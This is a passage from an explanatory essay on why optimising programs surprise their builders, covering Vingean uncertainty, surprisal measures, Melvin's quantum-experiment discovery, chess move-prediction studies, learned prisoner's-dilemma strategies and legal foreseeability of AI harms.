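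Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that unpredictable moves are not evidence of skill. An observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects their games to go very differently. If the observer gives blunders a total probability of 5% on each move, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one blunder in 40 moves.

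A move that the observer thought unlikely probably has a strength the observer missed if Deep Blue made it, and is probably a mistake if RandomBlue did. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* similarly pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, but is just as certain to lose as Deep Blue is to win. To interpret a strange move, the observer needs other evidence that the program is good, such as its past results.

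### When the output is easy to predict

The argument doesn't apply when the observer can already find the best answer. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains in which people know the optimal play. Anyone who has looked up the solution to Connect Four can predict that a perfect program will start in the centre column.

Some processes also have shortcuts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin starts on heads and is turned over once a minute. It will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, so nobody has to imagine the 100 turns. A shortcut can also give only part of an answer. The last digit of 48,271 × 90,633 must be 3, because 1 × 3 = 3, but finding the other digits takes more work.

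A manager at the delivery firm could also have asked what the objective rewarded and predicted, without running the program, that the faster driver would get all the hours.

Builders are surprised for at least two reasons. Some could have predicted the result but did not examine their objective closely enough. Others, like Deep Blue's programmers, had no practical way to predict it. Checking the objective more carefully helps only with the first kind of surprise.

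### Measuring surprise

Information theory measures the surprise of an event by how improbable the observer thought it was. If the observer gave it probability p, its surprisal is

−log₂ p,

measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprisals of independent events add up, so ten heads in a row come to 10 bits.

A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, slightly more than 13 heads in a row. AlphaGo gave these odds for a person playing move 37. The figure therefore applies to an observer who expected the program to play like a person. Observers with other beliefs would be less surprised:

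| What the observer believed | Probability of move 37 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The program plays like a human professional | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| It does so with 90% probability, and otherwise picks any empty point at random | about 1 in 2,500 | 11.3 bits |
| All of the roughly 325 empty points are equally likely | 1 in 325 | 8.3 bits |

By this measure, a person who knows only the rules is less surprised by move 37 than an expert is. But a routine move would surprise that person just as much, and the expert is usually much less surprised than they are.

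The same calculation can measure how well someone or something predicts human chess moves. A person who considers 30 legal moves equally likely has a surprisal of 4.9 bits whichever one is played. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a program trained to predict human moves. The program's perplexity of 4.07 corresponds to about 2 bits of surprisal per move, roughly the same as guessing among four equally likely moves.

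Surprisal can also reveal overconfidence. An observer's probabilities imply an average surprisal, called the entropy. If the results are regularly more surprising than that, the observer was too sure of the predictions. Builders could test themselves by writing down probabilities before a run. If an outcome they gave a probability of zero happens, its surprisal is infinite, which is a good reason not to call a result impossible without a proof.

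Surprisal differs from the everyday idea of surprise in one important way. Any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses has a surprisal of 100 bits, but most such sequences surprise nobody. Another measure, Bayesian surprise, asks how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It is usually defined as

Σ p′ log₂(p′/p),

where p is the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and p′ its probability afterwards. An ordinary-looking sequence of tosses hardly changes anyone's belief that the coin is fair, so its Bayesian surprise is close to zero. A physicist who raises the probability that a supposed limit is wrong from 1% to 99% has a Bayesian surprise of 6.5 bits.

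### Ten dimensions instead of nine

Krenn could trace one surprise from his program, Melvin, to a particular mistaken belief. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced Melvin, which places parts such as beam splitters and holograms on a virtual table, calculates the quantum state that the arrangement would produce, and checks whether the photons are entangled in a useful way. Melvin adds useful groups of parts to its toolbox and can then use each group as a single part.

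In *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) estimate the size of the search space. If each of 15 parts can be chosen and placed in 120 ways, there are 120¹⁵, or about 10³¹, arrangements. Melvin uses quick checks to reject unpromising arrangements before it starts the slow calculations.

The researchers also gave Melvin a broad objective, accepting many different patterns of entanglement rather than one particular quantum state. This made a useful result more likely and allowed for one that nobody had thought to ask for.

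Krenn explained the dimensions of entanglement to Dharna and colleagues by comparing the photons' states to colours. In a three-dimensionally entangled pair, the photons are both red, both green or both blue, and all three possibilities exist together. With one such pair from each of two crystals, he expected at most nine combinations. He thought the other parts of the setup could rearrange these but not add a tenth.

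The search used about 50,000 hours of processor time and found 21 different entanglement structures. All but one stayed within the limit of nine dimensions, and the exception had ten.

The simulator's result was correct. Krenn had programmed how each part affects light, and the tenth dimension followed from those rules. For his own prediction, he had taken a shortcut and multiplied the possibilities for the two crystals, which left out arrangements in which a single crystal produces all four photons. His predicted limit held for 20 of the 21 structures, so most of the program's results would have given him no reason to doubt it.

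Melvin had rediscovered a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel introduced in 1991. Krenn and colleagues point out that the technique was not in Melvin's toolbox. The rules did, however, allow an arrangement of parts that used it. A physicist who knew the 1991 experiment well might have been less surprised by the result.

Krenn and colleagues suggest that people might never have found such ideas without a computer. This is hard to judge, because people had already found the technique but had not yet applied it to entanglement in many dimensions. Someone familiar with both subjects could perhaps have done so.

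The result also led to a discovery outside Melvin's search. When Krenn's group counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked up these numbers in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found them in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The same numbers count the ways to divide a tournament of two, four, six or eight players into rounds so that everyone plays in every round and meets each opponent once. Physicists can now answer some questions about quantum experiments by translating them into questions about graphs.

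### How common surprises are

Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented, that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. But they hand-picked the stories, which could have come from 100 searches or from a million, so the collection doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

Lehman and colleagues note that many surprises go unreported. A researcher who finds a strange result may treat it as a bug, fix the program and run it again. There are therefore fewer published stories than surprises, though the stories can still make surprises seem more typical than they are.

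Chess allows a better comparison, because websites store millions of human games and a program can choose a move in every position. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) compared programs with players at nine skill levels. They used about 500,000 positions for each level, leaving out each side's first five moves and moves made in a hurry. They also trained a program called Maia to predict human moves.

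According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a chess player has more than 30 available moves per turn on average, so a program that moved at random would match a person about 3% of the time. Ordinary chess programs do far better, although nobody designed them to imitate people:

| Moves compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random legal move and human move | about 3% |
| Stockfish and human players of average to good strength | 33–41% |
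| Leela and the same players, at best | 46% |
| Strongest tested versions of Stockfish and Leela | 47% |
| Stockfish and players rated over 2000, at best | 44.6% |
| Leela and players rated over 2000, at best | 48.7% |

The figures for players rated over 2000 come from *Maia-2*. Stockfish and Leela disagreed with each other about as often as Leela disagreed with strong human players. The strongest version of Leela chose the same move as one version of Maia in 63% of positions. Maia chooses the move it estimates to be most typical of humans, so a superhuman program often plays the move we would expect from a person.

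People disagree with one another too. The highest accuracy in predicting human chess moves comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), whose program Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in fast online games. If players chose the most popular move 57% of the time in every position, two players would both choose it about a third of the time. The same person may also choose differently on another day, so no program could predict human moves perfectly.

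A chess program's moves differ from a person's much more often than they surprise people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that human moves were harder to predict when the best two moves were nearly equal in quality. In such positions, a person and a program can easily choose different moves that are both ordinary. They are more likely to agree when only one move is good, such as recapturing a piece.

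Looking ahead seems to be part of why programs play differently from people. Maia normally picks a move without searching. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had it explore just ten lines of play first, its accuracy in predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. But stronger programs were not generally less like people. The strongest version of Leela matched human moves more often than weaker versions did, and Stockfish matched the moves of good players more often than those of weak players.

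A game can be new even if most of its moves are familiar. Suppose Maia-3 has a 57.1% chance of predicting each of a person's next 40 moves, independently of the others. It would get all 40 right about once in five billion games. So observers can find most moves unsurprising and still have almost no chance of predicting the whole game.

These rates apply only to chess, where people have had centuries to find good moves. In a field where people have little experience, such as pixelated amplifier design, a search may produce unfamiliar solutions much more often.

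### Rediscoveries by learning programs

Searches also find solutions that people already know. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common corner sequences, and the LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dharna and colleagues describe a later method, M-FOS, whose agents learned extortion, a less friendly strategy that theorists had described only about ten years earlier, in 2012.

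In a common version of the game, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperating opponent gets 5, and the opponent gets nothing. An extortioner adjusts its chances of cooperating so that, on average,

its score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1),

where χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, every extra point the opponent earns gives the extortioner three. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.9 points a round and gives the extortioner about 3.7.

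Dharna and colleagues point out that with slightly different timing, people might have credited the machine with discovering extortion. The agents would have learned the same strategy either way. A result counts as new only if nobody has published it, but it can still surprise anyone who hasn't read about it.

Learning programs can also go beyond the known strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 others, including many classics. All the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the full collection, but in tournaments with random errors, a strategy designed by a person was also among the best. A learning program can therefore arrive at an old strategy or a new one in the same simple game, depending partly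 on its opponents.

### Foreseeability in law

The difference between predicting an outcome and predicting the exact steps matters when an AI system injures somebody. In negligence cases, courts generally hold people responsible only for harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. Scherer asked in 2016 what would happen if a system learned from experience after its sale and did something its designers had not expected.

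Even careful designers can't control or predict everything a learning system will experience. Scherer argued that a court might therefore treat that experience as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the designer of liability for the harm. The victim might then have nobody to claim compensation from. But he also noted that designers intend these systems to behave in ways nobody can fully foresee, even if they don't intend the particular act.

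One reply is that the law often requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Britain's highest court accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the workers' employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

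By the same reasoning, the maker of a self-driving car can foresee that it might hit a pedestrian without knowing which combination of light, weather and software would cause the accident. The reply is convincing for familiar dangers like this one, but weaker when people can reasonably disagree about what kind of harm occurred. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided soon after the Edinburgh case, a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a little later, burning a worker. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and did not hold the company liable.

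Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that courts should not expect ordinary people to foresee harmful AI behaviour. People judge others by what they have in common, such as biology and everyday experience, which is a poor guide to an AI system. The companies that create the systems could foresee much more by testing them, but currently have little incentive to. Rane would make liability depend on how responsibly each party acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies. She also wants regulators to require tests and published results.

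Rane cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the company argued that the driver should have intervened. In 2025, the jury accepted part of this argument, assigning two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, although Rane writes that the jury found it unconvincing.

Her proposal requires companies to find out what their systems tend to do, not to predict every action. Tests can still miss rare behavior. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a company that tests it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and one that tests it 30,000 times has about a 95% chance. A product with a million uses a day would do it about 100 times daily, so a company that sells on that scale has good reason to test far more.

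The European Union's product liability rules depend less on foreseeability, because an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume either point in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A directive adopted in 2024 explicitly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and rules from 1985 apply to older ones.

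Under the new directive, courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can generally still defend themselves by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just because its engineers missed a relevant paper.
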